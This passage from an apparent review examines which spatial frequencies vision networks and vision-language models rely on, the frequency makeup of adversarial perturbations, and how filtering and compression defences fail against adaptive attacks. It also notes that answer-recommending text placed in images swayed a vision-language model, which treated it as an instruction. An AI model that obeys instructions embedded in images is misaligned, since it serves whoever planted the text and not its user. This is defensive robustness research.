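| RegNetY-128GF | Very large convolutional | 3.0 |
| ViT-B | Medium transformer | 3.5 |
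| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 4.0 |
| ViT-S | Small transformer | 4.2 |
| VGG-11 | Older convolutional | 5.4 |

Among the transformers, larger networks had narrower channels, and the largest convolutional networks had channels as narrow as any transformer's. Network size seems to matter at least as much as architecture, but larger networks are often also trained on more data, and these figures can't separate the effects of size and data.

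### Shape bias and adversarial robustness

Subramanian and colleagues asked whether channels could also explain why networks differ from people in shape bias and vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. They described each channel by its width, its centre and the network's sensitivity to noise at the peak.

Together, these three properties explained 51 per cent of the variance in shape bias among the 76 networks. Channel width alone explained 29 per cent, and networks with narrower channels were more likely to classify images by shape. Most networks chose the shape in only 10 to 20 per cent of the pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Transformers and the largest convolutional networks did so more often. Since the largest networks also tend to have narrow channels, scale or training data could account for some of the correlation.

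*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt the shape-bias test. The score is a ratio, so a network that identifies 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent. The score can therefore rise because a network has become worse at textures instead of better at shapes. The textures are also hard to recognise. People's agreement when naming them was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. Networks' shape scores mostly tracked how well they recognised edge drawings, not silhouettes. The 51 per cent is therefore a correlation between a coarse measurement of channels and a questionable measurement of shape bias.

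Among adversarially trained networks, the three channel properties explained 66 per cent of the variance in robust accuracy, but the more robust networks had wider channels, less like the human one. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. They cite the result for shape bias and the finding that, among networks without adversarial training, those with narrower channels tended to have higher robust accuracy. But adversarial training, the only method in their comparison that clearly produced robust networks, widened the channel.

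The figure of 66 per cent is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the series consisted of only ten versions of ResNet-50. One had no adversarial training, and the supplement lists three as too inaccurate for the masking test. Three unrelated properties would on average explain a third of the variance among ten networks by chance, and half among seven. The attack was also unusually strong, with a budget of a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 levels. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a more common budget of 4 levels, the correlation with width among adversarially trained networks disappeared. They think this is because even weak adversarial training was enough for the networks to resist the smaller attack, which left little variation to explain.

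Low contrast may be part of the reason why adversarially trained networks seemed to have wide channels. The masking pictures had a fifth of their normal contrast, and Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training makes networks worse at recognising low-contrast pictures. If a network's accuracy is barely above 50 per cent without noise, a little noise in almost any band will push it below 50 per cent, which makes the network's channel look wide. An analysis in the supplement that adjusts for each network's accuracy without noise gave very similar channels, but the researchers tried it on only some of the networks.

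### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Its layers then mix information between tokens, a step called self-attention. According to earlier work described in *Beyond Compression* (2026), this mixing acts as a low-pass filter because averaging tokens reduces the differences between neighbours, and each layer reduces them further.

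*HAFI-VLM* (2026) measured the balance of frequencies layer by layer in three large transformers: CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions; DINOv2, trained without labels; and one trained on labelled pictures. Each had its own pattern, which stayed nearly the same whether the pictures came from tests of texture, reading or general reasoning. In many vision-language models, a transformer like these processes the picture before the language model combines it with the question, so the transformer produces the same tokens whether the user asks about the overall scene or small print.

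These measurements are of frequencies across the grid of tokens, not frequencies in the picture. With patches 14 pixels wide, a 224-pixel picture becomes a grid of 16 by 16 tokens. A pattern across that grid can have at most 8 cycles from one side to the other, so finer detail has to be encoded in the numbers within each token. A transformer could smooth out the differences between tokens and still use a good deal of fine detail, so the measurements don't show that transformers rely on low frequencies in the picture.

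### Vision-language models

Some newer tests use methods from the study of human vision. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured models' contrast sensitivity at a range of spatial frequencies by asking them about images. The models' sensitivity curves varied widely, and some had no peak at middle frequencies. Most models were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025) compared 45 models with people on nine tests of detecting and matching simple patterns. In some model families, the models that classified pictures more accurately also seemed to match people better on some of these tests. Neither result shows which frequencies the models use to recognise objects.

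*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures altered by shifting, cropping, resizing, rotating or adding text. For 38 per cent of the pictures, at least one of these alterations changed a small model's answer. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable. The researchers attribute the failures to a mismatch between coarse and fine information rather than to a simple reliance on low frequencies, but this is hard to establish from their experiment because the alterations affected many frequencies at once. Text that recommended a particular answer was the most disruptive alteration, largely because the model treated it as an instruction.

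The most direct comparison with people uses hybrid images. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) made hybrids of two different objects and asked 15 open-weight models which of 16 categories best described each image. They also collected ten answers per image from people, who used mobile phones and chose from eight categories. When an answer matched one of the two objects, people chose the object shown in low frequencies 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.1 to 61.0 per cent for the models.

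A preference for middle frequencies would produce the same result as a preference for low ones, because the low-frequency object contained both. The pictures were 448 pixels wide, and this object kept everything below 15 per cent of the maximum frequency, or about 34 cycles per image. That includes the whole band of 11 to 32 cycles that people use in the masking experiments. The small phone screens probably also favoured the low-frequency object, as Gavrikov and colleagues point out.

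With a boundary of about 11 cycles per image, the four models in this test nearly always chose the high-frequency object, but at about 67 cycles they chose the low-frequency one more than 90 per cent of the time. The boundary at which the two objects are equally likely to be chosen must therefore be somewhere near 34 cycles for the models and lower for people, at least when people view the images on phones.

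Much of the remaining gap could come from how finely a model divides the picture. Gavrikov and colleagues reduced the number of tokens per picture in one model, Gemma-4-E4B, from 1,120 to 70 without retraining it. Its share of low-frequency choices rose from 42.1 to 80.5 per cent, almost exactly the human figure. Coarser tokens average out fine detail, so this rise doesn't mean that the model had begun to see as people do.

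The best prompts asking for coarse shapes raised the low-frequency share to between 56 and 70 per cent, depending on the model. Learned tokens inserted into the part of the model that processes the picture raised the share to about 99 per cent in the two models where the researchers tried them, and similar tokens could push the same models towards high frequencies instead.

None of these newer studies repeats the masking experiment on objects, so their results cannot be compared directly with those of the 76 networks from 2023. The hybrid test includes three successive Qwen models of the same size. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 chose the low-frequency object 51.3, 56.8 and 54.0 per cent of the time respectively. These figures do not move steadily towards the human one.

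## The frequencies of adversarial perturbations

Standard attacks on convolutional networks produce perturbations that have a much larger share of their power at high frequencies than photographs do, so the third step of the argument for filtering is roughly true of them. It isn't true of all adversarial perturbations, because attackers can fool the same networks with perturbations that contain only low frequencies. The frequencies an attack uses depend on the network's design, its training images and the attack method.

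### Measuring a perturbation's spectrum

Shao and colleagues use a typical procedure:

1. Run the attack on many pictures and keep the perturbations that changed the network's answer.
2. Take the Fourier transform of each perturbation and square the amplitudes.
3. At each frequency, add up the power over all orientations.
4. Divide by the perturbation's total power, so that every perturbation counts equally.
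5. Average the results over all the pictures.

They treat the result as a profile of the network's own sensitivities, because an attack with a limited budget should spend it where it does the most damage. A little algebra shows when this is right. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ g · δ

where g is the gradient, meaning how fast the loss grows as each pixel value increases, and the sum runs over the pixels. Summing over gratings instead of pixels gives the same total, up to a constant. If the budget limits the sum of the squared changes, the best perturbation is proportional to g, and so

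|Δ(u, v)|² ∝ |G(u, v)|²

where Δ and G are the Fourier transforms of δ and g. The perturbation's power at each frequency is then proportional to the square of the network's sensitivity there.

The more common budget limits the largest change to any one pixel. The best perturbation then raises a pixel by the full ε where g is positive and lowers it by ε where g is negative. As Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, this moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies. If g were a pure grating of 10 cycles per image, the perturbation would be stripes with hard edges, with about 81 per cent of its power at 10 cycles and the rest at 30, 50 and higher. This probably doesn't matter very much in practice, since Shao and colleagues got much the same profile with both kinds of budget, three budget sizes and a simpler one-step attack.

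*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared the spectra of perturbations with the spectra of the patterns that networks had learned to respond to. The correlations were only 0.24 to 0.50, although theory predicts a perfect match for the simplest networks. The paper's explanation is that a perturbation only has to change the network's answer, so it need not use every pattern that affects the network.

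Yin and colleagues warn that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not well defined, because they also depend on how the attacker makes the perturbation. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, searches for perturbations through a generative model, a network that produces pictures from a compact code. Its perturbations have most of their power near the lowest frequencies, whereas those from attacks that adjust the pixels directly have a much broader spread.

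### Comparison with photographs

Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network have roughly the same strength at every grating, as white noise does. Shao and colleagues found that perturbations against networks trained on ImageNet have low power at the lowest frequencies and power that increases towards the highest. These findings are more compatible than they seem, because Yin and colleagues plotted each grating separately, while Shao and colleagues added up all the gratings at each frequency. There are more gratings at higher frequencies, so a spectrum that is flat on the first kind of plot rises on the second.

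The half-power frequency, below which half of the power lies, is a useful summary. The following values are for a picture 224 pixels wide and leave out the mean brightness and the finest diagonal gratings.

| Average power of one grating | Half-power frequency | Share of power from 56 to 112 cycles per image |
|---|---|---|
| The same at every frequency (white noise) | 79 cycles per image | 75% |
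| Falls as 1/f | 56 | 50% |
| Falls as 1/f² (a typical photograph) | 11 | 15% |

Even a faint perturbation can be much stronger, relative to the picture, at high spatial frequencies than at low ones. Suppose that an attack changes every pixel by 4 levels, up or down, with a flat spectrum, and that the picture's brightness has a standard deviation of 64 levels. The perturbation then has 6.25 per cent of the picture's contrast overall, but about 0.25 per cent in the lowest octave (1 to 2 cycles per image) and 14 per cent in the top octave.

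Photographs are so weak at high frequencies that random noise stands out against them in the same way. An attack that treated all frequencies alike would therefore look "high-frequency" by this comparison, so the comparison doesn't show that the attack favours high frequencies.

### Proposed causes

One explanation is that networks rely on features that are faint but predictive. Yin and colleagues' network, for example, recognised ImageNet pictures from high frequencies that are nearly invisible. A network that uses a faint pattern has to amplify it, and it will amplify an attacker's imitation just as much. Imitating or cancelling a faint pattern also takes only a small perturbation. In a photograph with a 1/f² power spectrum, a grating of 56 cycles per image has an eighth of the amplitude of a grating of 7 cycles, so an attacker needs only an eighth of the amplitude to cancel it.

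*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) argues more generally that high-frequency features are less robust than low-frequency ones, and that standard networks are fragile because they rely more on the high ones. Maiya and colleagues object that the evidence came from CIFAR-10. They ran the same test on ImageNet and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version with 64×64-pixel images. The test removes one frequency at a time and measures how much the network's output changes. On both datasets, low frequencies mattered most even in networks with ordinary training.

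Ortega Caro and colleagues look for the cause in the network's design. The filters that a convolutional network applies across an image are usually only a few pixels wide. Under the Fourier uncertainty principle, a filter confined to a small area can't also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. A filter 3 pixels wide responds in almost the same way to gratings of 1 and 2 cycles per image, because neither changes much over 3 pixels. They argue that training such a network therefore pushes energy into high frequencies, and that extra layers strengthen the effect.

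They tested this by training small networks of four designs on CIFAR-10. As predicted, perturbations had the most high-frequency energy when the filters were small and shared across the picture. Small filters with separate weights at each position produced less of it, and so did shared filters as wide as the picture. In another experiment, they gave every picture a faint signal that revealed its category. The signal occupied a ring of low, middle or high frequencies, and it was a thousand times weaker in the high ring than in the low one. Networks with three hidden layers scored as follows on new pictures containing the same signals.

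| Design | Low-frequency signal | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, shared across the picture | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Small filters, separate at each position | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Filters as wide as the picture | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| No filters (every pixel connected to every unit) | 100% | 46% | 41% |

Without a hidden signal, networks like these scored about 35 to 41 per cent, so most of the designs made very little use of the middle- and high-frequency signals, but the network with small shared filters used them almost perfectly.

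This is good evidence that design matters, although the networks were far simpler than practical ones. The uncertainty principle explains less than the experiments do. It implies that a small filter must respond to a broad range of frequencies, but not that it must respond most strongly to high ones. A 3-pixel blur, for example, responds most strongly to low frequencies.

The perturbations also depend on the training images. When Ortega Caro and colleagues trained the same network designs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little useful fine detail, the perturbations did not differ between designs. A design that can pick up high frequencies evidently does so only if they help with the task.

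### Attacks with low frequencies alone

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) tested whether attacks need high frequencies. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and let the attack change only the low-frequency components. They attacked ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Component k of the discrete cosine transform completes k/2 cycles across the picture, so their settings can be converted to cycles per image.

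| Frequencies the attack could use, in each direction | Numbers it could adjust | Success | Root-mean-square change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 levels |
| Below 14 cycles per image | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| Below 7 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| Below 3.5 | 147 | 56% | 3.2 |

The attack still succeeded every time with 1/64 of the numbers to adjust, and the changes were only about 1.6 times as large. Filtering out all frequencies above 14 cycles per image would leave this attack intact but remove most of the band that people use.

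Guo and colleagues also added random noise that wasn't designed to fool the network. Noise below 14 cycles per image changed the network's answer more often than noise of the same size spread over all frequencies. This helps attackers who can't see inside a network and have to try one perturbation after another. Restricting one such attack to low frequencies cut the median number of tries from 4,020 to 1,128.

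These attacks could succeed because they have fewer numbers to search through rather than because they use low frequencies. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested these explanations separately by restricting attacks to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequency components. Low frequencies always worked best. The attacked models included an adversarially trained network and the top four defences from a 2017 competition, each of which added a processing step in front of that network.

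Low-frequency attacks were about as successful against the defended networks as against an undefended one. The defences had mainly reduced vulnerability to perturbations with plenty of high-frequency content, such as those from standard attacks. Restricting the attack to low frequencies made it somewhat weaker against the undefended network, so ordinary networks are vulnerable at other frequencies too and not especially at low ones.

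In their main comparisons, Sharma and colleagues kept 128 by 128 components out of 299 by 299, so their "low" frequencies go up to 64 cycles per image. This range includes the whole human band and an octave above it.

The result did not hold on CIFAR-10. When perturbations could use all frequencies, the attack fooled an adversarially trained network on 55 per cent of pictures. The rate fell to 37 per cent when they were limited to frequencies below 4 cycles per image, and to 26 per cent below 2. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the pictures, which have too few frequencies for the restriction to help. But the two networks' adversarial training also differed. The ImageNet network had trained partly on perturbations made against other networks, and the CIFAR-10 network on stronger attacks against itself. Either picture size or training could explain why only the ImageNet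 network was especially vulnerable at low frequencies.

### Differences between datasets

Maiya and colleagues argue that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset. They measured how strongly each frequency component of a perturbation affects a network's strongest output. In ordinarily trained networks, the most influential components were at high frequencies for CIFAR-10 and at low to middle frequencies for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet. They repeated the measurement with a second network design and with shrunken images to check that neither network design nor image size explained the difference.

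They also trained networks on pictures missing 90 per cent of the components in the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by about 2 percentage points for CIFAR-10, 10 for Tiny ImageNet and 35 for ImageNet. The networks therefore seem most vulnerable at the frequencies they need for the task.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) supports part of this. It reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 were sensitive to both low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations, while those trained on Tiny ImageNet were much more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. It also reports that perturbations shift towards low frequencies when a network takes more of its information from those frequencies, so the dataset can't be the only factor. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) similarly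 found that a standard ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart did.

These results seem to contradict Shao and colleagues, who found that adversarial perturbations for ImageNet networks had the most power at high frequencies. Part of the conflict may come from how each group adds up the power. If the average power of a single grating falls as 1/f, the low-frequency gratings are individually the strongest, but each octave has twice the total power of the one below it because it contains four times as many gratings.

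Maiya and colleagues found that ImageNet perturbations are low to middle in frequency, but most of the power could still lie above the band that people use, because of how the paper defines "low". It numbers frequencies from 0 to 63, as JPEG does for blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and calls the first half "low". Apart from uniform brightness, the coarsest pattern in a block is half a cycle across 8 pixels, which is 14 cycles per image in a 224-pixel picture. The "low" half also includes upright stripes of up to 98 cycles per image.

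### Convolutional networks and transformers

If Ortega Caro and colleagues are right, the perturbations of vision transformers should have lower frequencies than those of convolutional networks, because transformers make little use of convolution. The researchers trained transformers on CIFAR-10 and compared them with a convolutional network, whose training they stopped early to keep its accuracy similar, at about 80 per cent. The transformers' perturbations did have more low-frequency energy. Giving each patch its own weights in the first layer, which removes one of the few remaining convolutional features, lowered the frequencies further.

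None of this made the transformers safer. The attack still succeeded on at least 99.7 per cent of pictures for the three standard transformers. How easily an attack can find a perturbation is a separate question from which frequencies the perturbation contains.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, used a different method to compare larger networks. They attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in four ways, mostly with a budget of 8 levels. They then passed the attacked and original pictures through a low-pass filter and recorded the accuracy on each set as they gradually raised the cutoff.

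Convolutional networks were almost equally accurate on attacked and original pictures at low cutoffs. As the cutoff rose, their accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures climbed to about 40 per cent and then dropped to zero, while accuracy on the originals kept rising. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack on these networks acts through the middle and high frequencies. Transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked pictures at low cutoffs, and their accuracy on those pictures began to fall at a lower cutoff, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack on transformers acts through the low and middle frequencies.

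The two designs probably do differ, since the result agrees with that of Ortega Caro and colleagues, but the filtering method may exaggerate the difference. At a very low cutoff, a network that can't recognise the blurred original has no accuracy to lose to the attack, so the gap must be small whatever the perturbation contains. A transformer that copes better with blur would have a larger gap at the same cutoff even if its perturbations had the same spectrum. This might also explain why the 2023 study found Tiny ImageNet networks most vulnerable at low frequencies, while Chen and colleagues found little effect there in convolutional networks.

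Chen and colleagues also did not restrict the frequencies of their perturbations, so their results show which part of a standard attack fools a network, but not which frequencies an attacker could use. The two can differ, since Guo and colleagues fooled ResNet-50, a convolutional network, every time with frequencies below 14 cycles per image.

### Vision-language models

In 2026, Wani and colleagues tested attacks restricted to chosen frequency bands on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open-weight vision-language model, as it answered multiple-choice questions about 400 pictures. They used projected gradient descent with a budget of 8 levels, and after each step they removed all frequencies outside the chosen band from the perturbation.

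| Frequencies the attack could use | Attack success rate | Prediction flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The prediction flip rate is the share of pictures for which the model's answer changed. The attack success rate is lower, presumably because it counts only cases where the model ended up with a wrong answer. The model gets more than a third of such questions wrong without any attack, and a perturbation can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

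Restricting the attack to either low or high frequencies made almost no difference. If a defence removed one band completely, the attacker could use the other about as effectively. The percentages are weaker evidence of the attack's strength than they appear, because random noise alone changed about half of the model's answers, again with little difference between low and high frequencies.

Other models do have preferred frequencies. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports testing two InternVL3 models with disturbances of equal size in different frequency bands. Each model's accuracy fell most at the frequencies where it was best at detecting faint patterns. This fits the idea that a perturbation's effect follows the model's own sensitivity, but the evidence is limited to two models from one family.

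### Visibility and the perturbation budget

A budget on the largest pixel change is the same for every frequency. With a budget of 16 levels, an attacker could brighten the left half of a grey picture by 16 levels and darken the right half by 16, or brighten and darken alternate pixels by the same amount. Both changes use the whole budget, but people would notice the first much more easily.

The contrast sensitivity function explains much of the difference. If a 224-pixel picture spans 8 degrees, a grating of 14 cycles per image has 1.75 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human sensitivity. A grating of 112 cycles per image has 14 cycles per degree, and people need far more contrast to see it. Low-frequency changes also tend to show up as blotches in smooth areas such as sky, which have little contrast to hide them.

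*Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020) describes an attack with separate limits on the size of low-frequency and high-frequency changes, based on estimates of the smallest change a person would notice in each band. Raising either limit made the attack fool the network more often but also made the perturbation more visible. Raising the limit for low frequencies increased visibility much more, although the researchers measured visibility with an image-similarity formula rather than by asking viewers.

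Researchers disagree about whether low-frequency attacks are visible, largely because they use different budgets. Sharma and colleagues used the competition's budget of 16 levels and found that their low-frequency perturbations were plainly visible, though people could still recognise the object. Maiya and colleagues used 4 levels on ImageNet and describe such perturbations as imperceptible. Guo and colleagues say the same of theirs, which changed pixels by about 2 levels on average. All three groups judged visibility by looking at example pictures.

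Accuracy under a limit on the change at each pixel is not comparable with accuracy under a limit on the change at each frequency, unless the resulting changes are equally visible. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) limited the change to each frequency component within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Many small changes can add up at the same pixel, so a limit of 0.3 per cent allowed pixel values to change by up to 12 per cent of their range, or 31 levels. The attack left visible repeating patterns. An ordinary ResNet-18 was 58 per cent accurate under a pixel limit of 0.3 per cent, but 0 per cent accurate under a frequency limit of 0.3 per cent.

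Sharma and colleagues suggest that, because people can see low-frequency changes, a network that relied on low frequencies might not need adversarial training to resist the perturbations people can't see. That would require every successful low-frequency attack to be visible, and Guo and colleagues' results are evidence against this, at least for ordinary networks. A fairer perturbation budget would allow smaller changes at the frequencies people see best, but it would have to assume a viewing distance, because a grating has more cycles per degree when viewed from farther away.

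## Trials of defences that filter or inspect the input

A filter or compression step in front of a network can undo most attacks if the attacker doesn't know about it, but seldom if the attacker does. With one well-known compression defence, a network classified about 38 per cent of attacked pictures correctly when the attacker was unaware of the defence, and under 2 per cent when the attacker knew everything about it. Some later defences have done better, but the most successful goes far beyond filtering, using a second neural network to redraw the fine detail.

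These defences appeal to engineers because they need little or no change to the classifier. *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (2020) points out that most of the frequency-based ones assume high frequencies contribute more to adversarial perturbations than low ones.

### How JPEG compression removes detail

A low-pass filter weakens every high-frequency grating by a fixed proportion. JPEG, the common format for photographs, also discards mainly fine detail, but it does so by rounding. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, describe the steps:

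1. Convert the picture from red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Reduce the resolution of the colour channels, because people see fine variation in colour poorly.
3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and use the discrete cosine transform to express each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from uniform brightness to a fine check.
4. Divide the strength of each pattern by a step size and round the result to a whole number. The step sizes are generally larger for finer patterns, and a lower quality setting makes them all larger.

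To reconstruct the picture, the software multiplies the whole numbers by the step sizes and adds the patterns together again. A pattern of strength c with a step size of q therefore ends up with strength

c′ = q · round(c / q)

If a fine pattern has a strength of 12 and a step size of 100, an attack that adds 20 raises the strength to 32, which rounds to 0. Rounding therefore removes both the perturbation and the original detail. If a coarse pattern has a strength of 200 and a step size of 10, the same attack raises the strength to 220, and the perturbation remains after rounding.

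JPEG is a milder filter than those used in experiments on human vision. In SHIELD's 299-pixel-wide pictures, every pattern in a block except uniform brightness has at least about 19 cycles per image. The average brightness of the blocks carries most of the coarser variation, and JPEG rounds those averages in quite small steps.

### Claimed gains in 2018 and 2019

SHIELD modifies ordinary JPEG compression by compressing each block at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. It also takes a majority vote among four copies of the network, each retrained on pictures compressed at one of those qualities.

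Das and colleagues tested the defence on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The attacker had full knowledge of the original network but none of the defence. DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The one-step and iterative attacks in the table could change each pixel by up to 4 levels.

| Defence | No attack | DeepFool | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
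| None | 75.6% | 9.8% | 18.4% | 7.5% |
| JPEG at quality 100 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 44.0% | 52.5% |
| JPEG at quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 65.6% |

SHIELD recovered 94 per cent of the accuracy lost to DeepFool, but JPEG at quality 100, which removes hardly any detail, recovered even more. DeepFool stops altering an image almost as soon as the classifier's answer changes, so a tiny disturbance of any kind can change it back. Success against DeepFool is therefore poor evidence that removing high frequencies helps. The results for the other two attacks are better evidence, because accuracy rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when JPEG quality was reduced from 100 to 20. The stronger compression lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 7 points.

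In *Feature Distillation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) argued that standard JPEG is unsuitable as a defence because its designers chose the rounding step sizes to suit human eyes. At quality 50, a one-step attack still succeeded 62 per cent of the time, and accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped by about 8 points. The perturbations were spread almost evenly over the 64 patterns, so coarsely rounding only the fine patterns left much of the perturbation in place.

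They calculated what step size would be enough to remove the perturbation. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the strength of a pattern can't change by more than 8ε. In the uniform pattern, for instance, each of the 64 pixels has a weight of 1/8, so the change is at most 64 × ε/8 = 8ε. If a strength is already a multiple of the step size q, it rounds back to that multiple as long as the change is less than q/2. A step size above 16ε therefore removes the perturbation. For a budget of 4 levels, that is a step size above 64.

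In an ordinary photograph, however, the strengths aren't multiples of q. With a step size q of 100, a strength of 40 rounds to 0. If the attack adds 20, the total of 60 rounds to 100, so compression turns a change of 20 into a change of 100. Liu and colleagues suggest rounding the strengths once in the camera, before an attacker can reach the picture, and again just before classification.

Such coarse rounding would ruin many pictures, so Liu and colleagues use smaller steps for the patterns that vary most in ordinary photographs. Accuracy on unaltered pictures then fell by less than 1 per cent, while accuracy on attacked pictures rose from about 20 to about 90 per cent. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the tests included the one-step and iterative attacks, the Carlini-Wagner attack (another search for very small perturbations) and a very simple attack through a substitute network.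 When Liu and colleagues tried an attack that took the defence into account, accuracy was about 60 per cent. The smaller steps are probably a weak point, because a perturbation confined to the patterns that use them can exceed half a step and survive the rounding.

*Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019) reports results from a competition in which networks sorted product photographs into 110 categories. A correct answer scored the size of the perturbation the network had withstood, and a wrong answer scored zero. An undefended ResNet-18 averaged 2.0. The average rose to 10.0 with adversarial training, 15.0 with suppression of high frequencies, and 19.1 with both. The filter beat adversarial training only against black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the network's parameters. Choosing the filter's width also meant trading robustness against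 accuracy.

### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows which frequencies a filter removes can put the perturbation into the ones it passes. With a low-pass filter, the standard attack does this automatically once the filter is included in the gradient calculation. JPEG looks harder to attack because it rounds values. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves all the rounded values unchanged, so the calculated gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction. Das and colleagues counted this as an advantage of compression.

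In their 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner explained why this advantage can be an illusion. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the network any more robust, a problem called gradient masking. The attack then fails and the measured accuracy is high, but harmful perturbations still exist, and a better search will find them.

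To get around the rounding in image compression, an attacker can run the real compression when calculating the network's answer, but treat it as leaving the picture unchanged when calculating the gradient. This works because a compressed picture looks much like the original. For defences that involve chance, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. An evaluation that uses such knowledge of the defence is called adaptive.

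*The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) reported an adaptive evaluation of SHIELD a year after the defence was introduced. Five of the six researchers had worked on the original. They replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation, the vote with an average, and the random compression with an average over SHIELD's four quality settings. They then attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures using projected gradient descent with a budget of 16 levels.

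| What the attacker knew | SHIELD's accuracy |
|---|---|
| (No attack) | 63.3% |
| The network's design only | 38.1% |
| The design and the defence, but no parameters | 21.4% |
| The design, the defence and one of the four networks | 20.3% |
| Everything | 1.7% |

The budget was four times as large as in the table from 2018, which accounts for some of the damage. But it was the same for all these attacks, so the fall in accuracy from 38.1 to 1.7 per cent must come from what the attacker knew. With full knowledge, the attacker could also choose which wrong label SHIELD gave. In 64.3 per cent of cases, SHIELD gave the label it had ranked least likely. Training the four networks separately from scratch reduced this to 48.9 per cent, but accuracy was still only 2.2 per cent.

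Cornelius and colleagues also found that the original program had cropped the edges off every test picture, which the attacks were not designed to handle. Further tests showed that the cropping had contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported robustness, so compression contributed less than the 2018 figures suggest.

### Detecting perturbations from frequency statistics

A service could refuse to classify a suspicious picture instead of trying to repair it. In *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, Wang and colleagues built a detector on the assumptions that perturbations and natural images differ in their distributions over frequency and in where each frequency appears. Fine detail in a photograph is concentrated around edges and textures, but a perturbation may also add it to smooth areas such as sky.

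To use both differences, the detector has to measure frequency and position together. A Fourier grating has an exact frequency but covers the whole picture. A wavelet, which is a small wave-like patch, has a definite position but a vaguer frequency. Wang and colleagues chose Krawtchouk functions as a compromise. Along a line of pixels numbered z = 0 to L, the simplest one is

K₀(z) = √( C(L, z) · P^z · (1 − P)^(L − z) )

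where C(L, z) is the number of ways to choose z things out of L, and P is a number between 0 and 1. This is a smooth bump centred near z = P · L, so changing P moves it along the line. The other functions in the family add more and more oscillations, which correspond to higher frequencies. Multiplying a horizontal function by a vertical one gives a two-dimensional pattern. The detector works as follows:

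1. A secret key controls a random-number generator, which selects the frequencies and positions to measure.
2. For each selected pattern, multiply the picture by the pattern pixel by pixel and add up the results.
3. Group these sums into bands of similar frequency and add up each band separately for each position. The totals are the picture's features.
4. Train a support vector machine, a standard method for finding a boundary between two groups, on the features of clean and attacked pictures. This is the only part that learns.

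On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues tested the detector on 15 combinations of five networks and three attacks. Half the test pictures were clean, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The detector's accuracy ranged from 81 per cent for projected gradient descent against VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) to 99 per cent for the one-step attack against Swin-B (a transformer).

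In practice, nearly all pictures are harmless, so false alarms are a serious problem. The published figures imply that, in the worst case, the detector flagged about 20 per cent of clean pictures. If one picture in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 200 false alarms for each attack in the worst case and about 12 in the best case.

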